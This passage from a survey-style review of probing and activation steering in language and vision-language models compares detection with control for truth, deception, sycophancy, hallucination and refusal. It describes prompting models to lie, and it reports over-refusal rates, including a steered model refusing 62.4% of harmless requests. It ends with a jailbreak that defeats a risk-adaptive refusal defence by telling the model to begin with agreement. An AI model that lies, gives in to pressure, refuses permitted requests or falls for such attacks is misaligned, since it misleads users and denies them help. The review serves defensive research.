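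*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. A probe's direction can therefore mix information the model uses with information it doesn't use.

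In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked this gap through the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each of eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, probes could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The models' own answers improved later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

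Steering along the probe direction did no better than random directions of the same size in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It helped in one and pushed the answer the wrong way in four, all within the first 2,000 steps. Chance alone would produce about two such exceptions, so the evidence of early harm is modest. The typical size of the reading in the largest model grew 57-fold during training, but the steering effect stayed close to zero. Xun concludes that the models increasingly represent the variable in a form that later layers do not use.

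The paper's subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal. The evidence that they become readable is strong, but the experiment did not show them becoming causal, because steering had no significant effect even in the fully trained models. Xun also steered only along probe directions. Steering along the difference in means would show how much of the failure comes from geometry instead.

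### Perfect detection of invented names

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly. To steer the model, they built a refusal direction from vocabulary vectors by taking the average for words such as "cannot" and subtracting the average for words that begin an ordinary answer. This direction detected invented names with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

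The difference in means between the two kinds of question also distinguished them perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more answers. Unequal noise cannot explain this failure, because the difference in means does not adjust for noise. The likelier reason is that the later layers respond to the name in another way. At layer 25, the state for the Norlandia question predicted the word fragment "Nor" with about 99% probability, so the model was mainly preparing to repeat the name.

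A second detection direction, made from vocabulary vectors for cautious and confident opening words, partly worked as a control, reducing invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, and Galeone and colleagues found similar values in three other models. They interpret this small overlap as a stable property of language models, but it may come from their word lists. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If all the words' vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these three words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

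Steering with the detection direction rotated 15 degrees towards refusal raised the refusal rate from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler ones. It caused one false refusal among 55 real questions. The comparison did not include the unrotated direction, so it is unclear whether the rotation itself helped. In a smaller pilot, results for the rotated and unrotated directions differed by one question out of 20.

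### Deception that can be read but not written

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found a similar gap for deception. Small language models answered factual questions either honestly or with a lie the prompt told them to tell. To compare models with different hidden states, Nyoma described each state by its cosine similarities to the states for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one model then detected lies in the others with an average AUROC of 0.93.

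Nyoma tried to steer Qwen2.5-1.5B using the average difference between its lying and honest states. Adding this difference to honest runs did not produce a plausible lie for any of the eight facts, and subtracting it from lying runs did not restore any of the eight true answers. An earlier, looser test had counted all eight honest runs as successes because the correct word was missing from the output, but the outputs were incoherent, such as "Harmony" in place of "Mercury".

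This is weaker evidence than the contrast between 0.93 and zero suggests. The probes that transferred between models did not use the steering direction. The lying prompts also told the model to play a role, so the steering direction may represent fiction more than deceit. The experiment tested only eight facts, and a method that works 31% of the time would fail on all eight in one experiment out of 20. In a separate test on GPT-2, steering towards honesty raised the number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, so it is sometimes possible to steer deception.

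### Does better detection predict better control?

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They found a direction by comparing a model's hidden states when it gave in with those when it held firm on the same question. They then ablated that direction at every layer and tested the model on other questions.

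| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in correct answers reversed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect, lowering the rate of reversed answers from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction affects the behaviour. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil also did not ablate random directions in the same models.

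The near-perfect probes in Pythia and Gemma show that a high AUROC does not guarantee control over the behaviour. A low AUROC is still a good reason to expect little control.

### Directions that push the wrong way

A direction that detects a behaviour can also strongly reduce that behaviour when added. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such directions in individual attention heads of three text models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding it made the model steadily less likely to choose them.

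The researchers deliberately searched for inverted directions and found three for each of 15 combinations of model and concept, so this result does not show how common they are. The inversion matters in practice because Inference-Time Intervention selects heads by how well they detect a concept and then pushes all of them towards it, so some pushes may cancel others.

Torop and colleagues tested for inverted heads without generating any text. They steered one head at a time, measured the readings in later heads, and reversed the sign for the steered head if those readings fell when the concept should have become stronger. The test classified 82% of 90 selected directions correctly, and reversing the signs improved Inference-Time Intervention in 27 of 30 experiments.

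### A VLM that reads depth backwards

The clearest evidence from VLMs concerns spatial questions. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. They repeated the questions with a plain grey image to see whether the answers depended on the photograph. Random guessing would score 50% on these questions.

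| Question | Probe accuracy | Model accuracy with photograph | Model accuracy with grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe detected above or below more accurately than any other relation, although the model answered questions about it poorly. Strengthening the corresponding direction raised the model's accuracy by 21 points with the photograph and by 19 points with the grey image. Nearly all of the improvement therefore did not depend on the photograph, and it gives little evidence that the model had hidden knowledge of what the photograph showed. Liao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's preference for answering "above". A constant preference cannot explain how the probe told the cases apart, but the probe may have used clues in the questions,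 since some objects are usually above others.

For depth, the model was less accurate with the photograph than without it, so it was using visual information with the wrong sign. Steering along the depth direction also moved the answers the wrong way. Seven of eight models showed this inversion. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating hidden states by about 180 degrees raised depth accuracy from 21% to 77%. A trained edit along one direction raised it by 58 points, while an edit along the probe's direction had no effect. An edit along a single direction could therefore correct the inversion, but the probe had found a different direction.

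The inversion depends on the task. In another benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the image correctly when asked which object was closer to the camera. The layer matters too. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, a 2026 paper on models that handle images and text, found that a probe on Chameleon-7B was highly accurate at every layer, but interventions worked only around an early one. In BAGEL, the information was readable in particular layers, but editing a single direction there had no effect.

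### When one direction does both jobs

Galeone and colleagues also found a direction that works for both reading and writing. When asked for JSON, a structured text format, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped it in the marks that open and close a code block. They subtracted the vocabulary vector for the code-block mark from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished the two formats, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the marks from every answer. The JSON remained valid and the answers correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

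This case is easy because the behaviour depends on the choice between two tokens, and the direction directly raises the score of one over the other. A direction calculated from hidden states in the two formats was almost perpendicular to this one. Other successes are less direct. Srivastav could both read and change a text model's output language along one direction, although the most effective layers varied between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best sentiment detectors were also good steering vectors.

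In VLMs, Decoder-as-a-Probe takes its direction from the gradient g and is designed so that the same direction can both read and write a concept. De Senneville and colleagues note that, if the linear approximation is accurate, steering along this direction raises the target word's score relative to the original word's by more than any other edit of the same size. An ordinary probe's direction is not chosen for its effect on the answer, which may be why it steered colours much less well.

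### What a sound claim of control needs

A convincing experiment needs **random directions of equal size**, as in the audit of refusal directions, and preferably many of them. If the chosen direction does better than 100 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 101. With ten, it is 1 in 11. Another way to report the result is

z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of the random effects

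If random directions change 4% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a direction that changes 10% has a z-score of 3.

A **dose-response curve** shows the effect at several steering strengths. The effect should grow over the range in which the text remains coherent, and negative strengths should usually have the opposite effect. The curve can reveal an inverted direction or an apparent success that begins only when the output breaks down. Strengths are easier to compare when they cause equal side effects, as in Sadeghi and Becker's study, though strengths that disrupt neutral text equally may not disrupt the task equally.

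The experiment also needs a **utility test**, because a model can score high on the target behaviour while performing worse on the task. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling language models, therefore scores the two separately. The experiment also needs to count a result as a success only if the model produces the intended output. Nyoma's first test showed that checking only whether the original answer has gone can be misleading.

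Finally, researchers should find the direction on one set of examples, choose its layer and strength on a second, and measure the effect on a third, **held-out** set. Otherwise, the best result from a large search may be partly luck. Liao and colleagues write in their main text that they chose the strength on validation data, but in their appendix they write that they varied it on the evaluation set. Their 21-point improvement may therefore be slightly too high, although a wide range of strengths helped.

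### FLIP's four criteria for VLMs

*FLIP* (Juanico and Atienza, 2026) proposes a stricter test for interventions in VLMs. Its intervention raises every entry of the final hidden state that is below a threshold to that threshold, and does not use a concept direction. With a threshold of 0, for example, (−1.2, 0.4, −0.1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0). Juanico and Atienza applied it to Qwen3-VL-4B on 7,056 COCO image-prompt pairs, asking the model to locate objects and, separately, to count them.

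An effect has to meet four criteria:

1. **A pattern across strengths.** Weak edits should do little, moderate ones should help and strong ones should cause harm. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of objects located rose by up to 5.9 percentage points at a threshold of 0, then fell 53 points below the original level at a threshold of 1.
2. **Agreement with a related visual task.** The strengths that improve locating objects should also reduce counting errors. They did, which suggests that the edit affects something the two tasks share.
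3. **Dependence on the arrangement of features.** The benefit should disappear when the entries of the hidden state are partly shuffled. It did, but shuffling also damages the model by itself, so this is weaker evidence than a matched random control.
4. **No similar gain on a control task.** Accuracy on left-or-right questions should not follow the same pattern. It stayed near its original level or declined.

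The fourth criterion needs care, because an edit that improves vision in general should also help with left-or-right questions. A task that does not depend on the image would be a better control for such an edit. The first criterion is not specific either, because clipping or shifting the hidden states produced a similar curve. Juanico and Atienza therefore require all four results together.

The overall pattern also appeared in Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL, but not when the researchers edited earlier layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. They present FLIP as a way to decide which effects deserve closer study, not as a steering method. To test a concept direction this way, researchers would still need to add random directions of equal size and, for a claim about vision, repeat the test without the image.

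## When should the model be steered, and how strongly?

A direction that passes every test of control can still do harm if a system applies it to inputs that need no correction. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, measured this harm in LLaVA-1.5-7B by moving its hidden states a fixed fraction of the way towards the average state of a refusal, whatever the request. The table gives the average success rate of attacks on five safety benchmarks and two measures of utility. In the last row, the fraction depends on how risky the request appears.

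| Distance moved towards refusal | Attack success | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 30.5 | 69.5% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 30.1 | 68.6% |
| 50% | 9.7% | 23.9 | 65.5% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 6.2 | 3.0% |
| Set by estimated risk | 6.7% | 30.5 | 69.5% |

At 75%, the model is safe but almost useless. No fixed strength gives both low attack success and full utility, but setting the strength from a reading comes close.

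### Separate vectors for the condition and the behaviour

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, worked on the same problem in text models. With a refusal vector added to every prompt, a small Qwen model refused even to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector c to decide whether to steer and a behaviour vector v to do the steering:

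h′ = h + αv if sim > θ, otherwise h′ = h

Here sim is the cosine between h and its projection onto c, which equals |h·c|/(‖h‖‖c‖). For the hidden state (3, 1, 2) and the condition vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), it is 2.6/3.74, or 0.69, so the model would be steered if the threshold were 0.5. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a non-linear function to the projection.

The two vectors come from different data. For refusal, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, and recorded hidden states at those openings. For the condition "harmful", they compared hidden states from 4,050 harmful prompts with those from harmless ones, averaging over all tokens of each prompt. A search then finds the best layer and threshold for the condition. It also chooses whether the similarity should be above or below the threshold, because in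 some layers a low similarity indicates a harmful prompt.

Because c only has to detect and v only has to steer, c can be a direction that detects well but controls poorly. MARS, by contrast, uses its refusal direction for both detection and steering. Conditions can also be combined, for example to refuse requests about hate speech or adult content, or to refuse everything except legal questions.

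CAST's gate is either open or closed, while other methods multiply the steering vector by a probe's output. *GAPS* (2026) notes that both kinds still apply the whole vector. *GAPS* instead adjusts steering separately for each entry of the hidden state.

### Choosing the sign of the edit

The question "What is the man holding?" has no single answer if the photograph shows several men. A helpful reply asks which man the user means or gives an answer for each. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tried to elicit such replies to ambiguous questions but not to clear ones.

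AmbiSteer's steering vector is the difference in means between replies that acknowledge the ambiguity and replies that pick one person. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicts whether the question is ambiguous. If it is, AmbiSteer adds the vector in layers 20 to 24 at each generation step. If not, it subtracts the vector, so it steers every input. AmbiSteer also requests the desired kind of reply in the prompt, because steering alone had little effect. Qwen3-VL-8B asked for clarification on 3% of ambiguous questions with steering alone, 44% with the prompt alone and 92% with both.

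The table shows how often three VLMs gave an appropriate kind of reply. Half of the 600 test questions in each dataset were ambiguous.

| Method | ClearVQA (ask which one) | AQuA (answer for each) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| Prompt, vector always added | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| Prompt, random sign | 52.2% | 60.1% |
| Prompt, sign from the probe (AmbiSteer) | 74.1% | 79.9% |
| Prompt, sign from the correct label | 92.0% | 83.3% |

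Across both datasets, prompting alone scored 61.6%, constant steering 59.0%, and AmbiSteer 77.0%. Constant steering increased appropriate replies to ambiguous questions, but it also produced the same kind of reply to 66.3% of clear questions, compared with 17.0% for AmbiSteer.

The last three rows show how much the probe's accuracy matters. A random sign is right half the time, so a probe with accuracy a should close a fraction 2a − 1 of the gap between a random sign and a perfect one. The probe's accuracy was 77.2% on ClearVQA and 93.8% on AQuA, so it should close 54% and 88% of the gap. It actually closed 55% and 85%. Better detection would therefore help a lot on ClearVQA but little on AQuA, where most of the remaining errors occurred even though the sign was right.

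A reply of the right kind can still contain false information. In a human check of 50 ambiguous AQuA questions per model, 9 to 16 replies covered several people or objects but described them incorrectly.

### Weakening attention heads after a warning

*VIB-Probe* makes its decision at every token and doesn't add a direction at all. Its detector is a small network that reads the outputs of all attention heads and compresses them into 256 numbers. A penalty during training encourages it to discard information that does not help predict hallucination. The intervention works as follows:

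1. Calculate a risk score s for the next token. If s is below a threshold, generate the token normally.
2. Otherwise, calculate the gradient g of the risk score with respect to each head's output o.
3. Select the 5% of heads with the largest values of |g·o|.
4. Multiply the output of each selected head by 1 − λ·max(0, g·o), then generate the token again.

With the published setting of λ = 0.001, a head for which g·o is 50 keeps 95% of its output. Scaling heads this way always lowers the detector's risk score when the edits are small, but it makes the text more accurate only if the heads that raise the score also cause the hallucination.

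In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method lowered CHAIR-S from 59.3% to 44.9% and CHAIR-I from 18.2% to 14.1%. Accuracy on POPE rose only from 82.6% to 83.7%, although the detector had a higher AUROC on POPE (0.97) than on captions (0.75). The caption results don't include length or recall, so some of the improvement could come from shorter captions.

The experiments do not test the same edit without the gate, so it is unknown how much the gate contributes. The threshold is the average score in the training data. If scores are spread evenly around that average, the gate would open for about half of tokens like those in the training data.

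### Predicting a vector for each input

A gate can control when a vector is added, but sometimes the right vector also depends on the input. In a safety example from *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025), the model should refuse a request for help with a crime but respond to a medical question by advising the user to see a doctor.

Each training request is paired with a desirable and an undesirable completion. A network with two layers and 100 hidden units learns to predict the difference between the resulting hidden states from the request alone. During use, the model processes the request, the network predicts a vector, and the system adds it to the hidden state of every generated token at one middle layer. Training the network takes about a minute or less once the hidden states are available.

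On POPE, the desirable completion starts with the correct answer and the undesirable one with the wrong answer. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.5% |
| Random, same size | 78.3% |
| Average of all training vectors | 79.4% |
| Predicted for each input | 83.6% |
| Calculated from the correct answer | 87.2% |

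Parekh and colleagues attribute the failure of the average vector to the variety of objects in the questions. A simpler explanation is that half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so half of the training vectors point from "no" to "yes", half point the other way, and they largely cancel out. To predict the right vector, the network has to detect whether the object is present, which it learned to do from labelled questions in the same benchmark. It may therefore work partly as a second classifier that corrects the model's answer. Even with vectors calculated from the correct answer, the model still got about one answer in eight wrong, so perfect prediction would not remove all the errors.

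The improvement was smaller for captions. The two CHAIR scores fell from 52.8% to 51.8% and from 17.3% to 16.1%, while recall rose by about two points.

In the safety experiment, predicting a separate vector for each input helped on legal, financial and medical questions, where 39.5% of answers recommended an expert, compared with 27.6% when using a single vector built only from refusals. These percentages are consistent with 76 test questions, in which case the difference is nine answers. The single vector reduced harmful answers about as much as the predicted vectors did, with no statistically significant difference.

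### Matching the strength to the risk

The method in the last row of the opening table is Multimodal Risk-Adaptive Steering, or MoRAS. Park and colleagues found that LLaVA pays little attention to dangerous parts of an image, so a direct reading of the request can miss the danger. They therefore take the reading from a modified request:

1. The model writes a brief description of the image. The system adds this description and a safety instruction to the request.
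2. The model generates three tokens in response. The score S is the cosine similarity between their probabilities and those of a typical refusal, with most weight on the first token.
3. A sigmoid function converts S into a risk r between 0 and 1, centred on the average score of 100 calibration requests.
4. The model answers the original request. For the first three tokens of the answer, the system edits the hidden state at the last layer:

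h′ = h + r(μ − h)

μ is the average hidden state at the same position in responses to 50 unsafe text requests. Suppose the original hidden state h is (2, 4, 1) and μ is (6, 0, 1). A risk of 0.1 moves h to (2.4, 3.6, 1), close to the original, and a risk of 0.9 moves it to (5.6, 0.4, 1), almost the refusal state μ.

The refusal vector μ − h differs for each request, and adding it at full strength always moves the state h to μ. A global vector, the average unsafe state minus the average safe one, reaches μ only if the request starts at the safe average. Park and colleagues report that attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded 8.3% of the time on average with the query-specific vector at the final layer and 25.9% with the global one. Their detailed results give lower averages: 6.6% for the query-specific vector and either 16.7% or 24.8% for the global one, depending on the source of the unsafe requests.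 The query-specific vector is clearly better either way. However, a full-strength edit at the last layer replaces the model's state with that of a refusal, so it resembles forcing the first words of the answer more than strengthening a concept.

Most of the protection comes from the modified request. When the model answered that request without steering, attack success on the SPA-VL benchmark fell from 47.2% to 7.1%, compared with 7.6% for the full method. But the MM-Vet utility score also fell, from 30.5 to 28.6, and the full method restored it. Steering helps here mainly by keeping the safety instruction from affecting harmless requests. LLaVA-OneVision-7B still lost some utility, with its MM-Vet score falling from 52.8 to 50.8.

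### Amplifying what the model already represents

A system can also use the reading itself as the size of the edit. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, do this for questions such as whether one object is left or right of another:

h′ = h + α[(h − μ)·v]v

Here h is the output of one attention head, μ is its average output, and v is the difference in means between two opposite answers, scaled to length 1. With their setting of α = 2.75, a reading 0.4 above or below average moves to 1.5 on the same side, while a reading at the average stays the same. The edit therefore strengthens whichever answer the head's output already points towards.

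The researchers chose the heads by activation patching on pairs of images in which two objects had swapped places, ranking the heads by how much patching each one changed the answer. They then kept the smallest group whose removal eliminated at least 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The table compares the method with the constant head-wise shift from Inference-Time Intervention, using the average change in F1 on questions about spatial relations.

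| Model | Heads steered | Constant shift | Projective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | −0.4 points | +7.2 points |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | −0.2 points | +6.3 points |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 12 | −0.2 points | +2.0 points |

The constant shift needs examples of wrong answers, so the researchers could not run it on tests where a model made no mistakes. This left only two of the eight tests for InternVL3.5, so the averages in that row are not directly comparable. Steering the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reproduce the gains of projective steering.

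The gains were uneven. Ministral improved by 24.0 points on front-or-behind questions about photographs but lost 2.3 points on above-or-below questions about computer-generated scenes. F1 on GQA, a set of general questions about images, also fell slightly, by 1.7 points in InternVL3.5 and 1.9 in Ministral. InternVL3.5's loss was almost as large as its gain on spatial relations.

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) apply a similar principle to unanswerable questions. They use a sparse autoencoder to find three features that are active when a VLM abstains and three that are active when it answers. During the prefill, their method strengthens the first group and weakens the second, in proportion to how active the abstention features already are. This limits unnecessary abstention on answerable questions. The method worked best when the image did not match the question, or the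 question did not match the answer options, and less well when only the correct option was missing. It has little effect if the abstention features stay inactive on an unanswerable question.

### What does a wrong reading cost?

The designs differ in what they need and in how they fail.

| Method | Data needed | Added computation | Result of a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 4,050 harmful prompts, plus harmless ones | One similarity calculation | A harmless request refused or a harmful one answered |
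| AmbiSteer | 728 to 1,800 examples per dataset | A linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B | A push towards the wrong kind of reply |
| *VIB-Probe* | Answers labelled for hallucination | A small network at every token, and a second attempt at flagged tokens | Useful heads weakened or a false word kept |
| Learning to Steer | About 1,200 requests for the safety task | A very small network, once per request | A vector for the wrong behaviour |
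| MoRAS | 50 unsafe texts and 100 calibration requests | An image description of about 18 to 35 tokens, and three test tokens | A harmless request refused or a harmful one answered |
| Projective steering | Pairs of images with objects swapped | A few dot products, after a costly search for heads | A wrong answer strengthened |

AmbiSteer's probe reads Qwen3-VL-8B even when the system steers InternVL3.5 or Molmo2, so steering those models requires an additional pass through Qwen3-VL-8B. Preparing MoRAS for LLaVA-1.5-7B takes less than 90 seconds. In the same measurements, AutoSteer, an earlier defence with a trained risk classifier, takes about 36 minutes, and ASTRA, which must first generate adversarial images, takes almost eight hours.

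A missed case usually leaves the model unsteered, but AmbiSteer always steers it in one of two directions. Its probe was wrong about roughly 137 of the 600 ClearVQA questions, and the models gave the wrong kind of reply to between 116 and 127 of these. Not steering when the probe is uncertain might avoid some of these errors, but Riedler and colleagues did not test this.

Where to set a threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let q be the probability that an input needs steering, B the benefit of steering it correctly and C the harm of steering it unnecessarily. Steering is worthwhile on average if qB > (1 − q)C, or

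q > C/(B + C)

If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system should steer whenever q, the estimated probability that the request is harmful, is above 10%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The rule works only if q reflects how rare harmful requests are in actual use. A detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests will overestimate q.

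A single gate, such as AutoSteer's, can often steer the model when it shouldn't and fail to steer it when it should. In tests by Park and colleagues, the model with AutoSteer refused 62.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are worded to resemble harmful ones, compared with 4.0% without steering and 7.2% with MoRAS. On FigStep, where the harmful text is inside the image, AutoSteer reduced attack success only from 59.3% to 55.0%.

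Scaling the strength softens such errors less than the formulas suggest, because the model tends to switch abruptly from answering to refusing as the strength increases. In the published examples, it usually refused harmful requests from a strength of about 0.4 and harmless ones from about 0.6. A harmless request with an estimated risk of 0.7 may therefore be refused outright instead of getting a slightly more cautious answer.

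An attacker can also target the risk estimate. Park and colleagues modified the requests in MM-SafetyBench by adding an instruction to begin the answer with words of agreement. This raised attack success from 2.6% to 28.9% against MoRAS, but only from 40.1% to 44.2% against the undefended model. MoRAS was probably affected more because it estimates risk from the first three tokens of a trial answer, which the added instruction changes.
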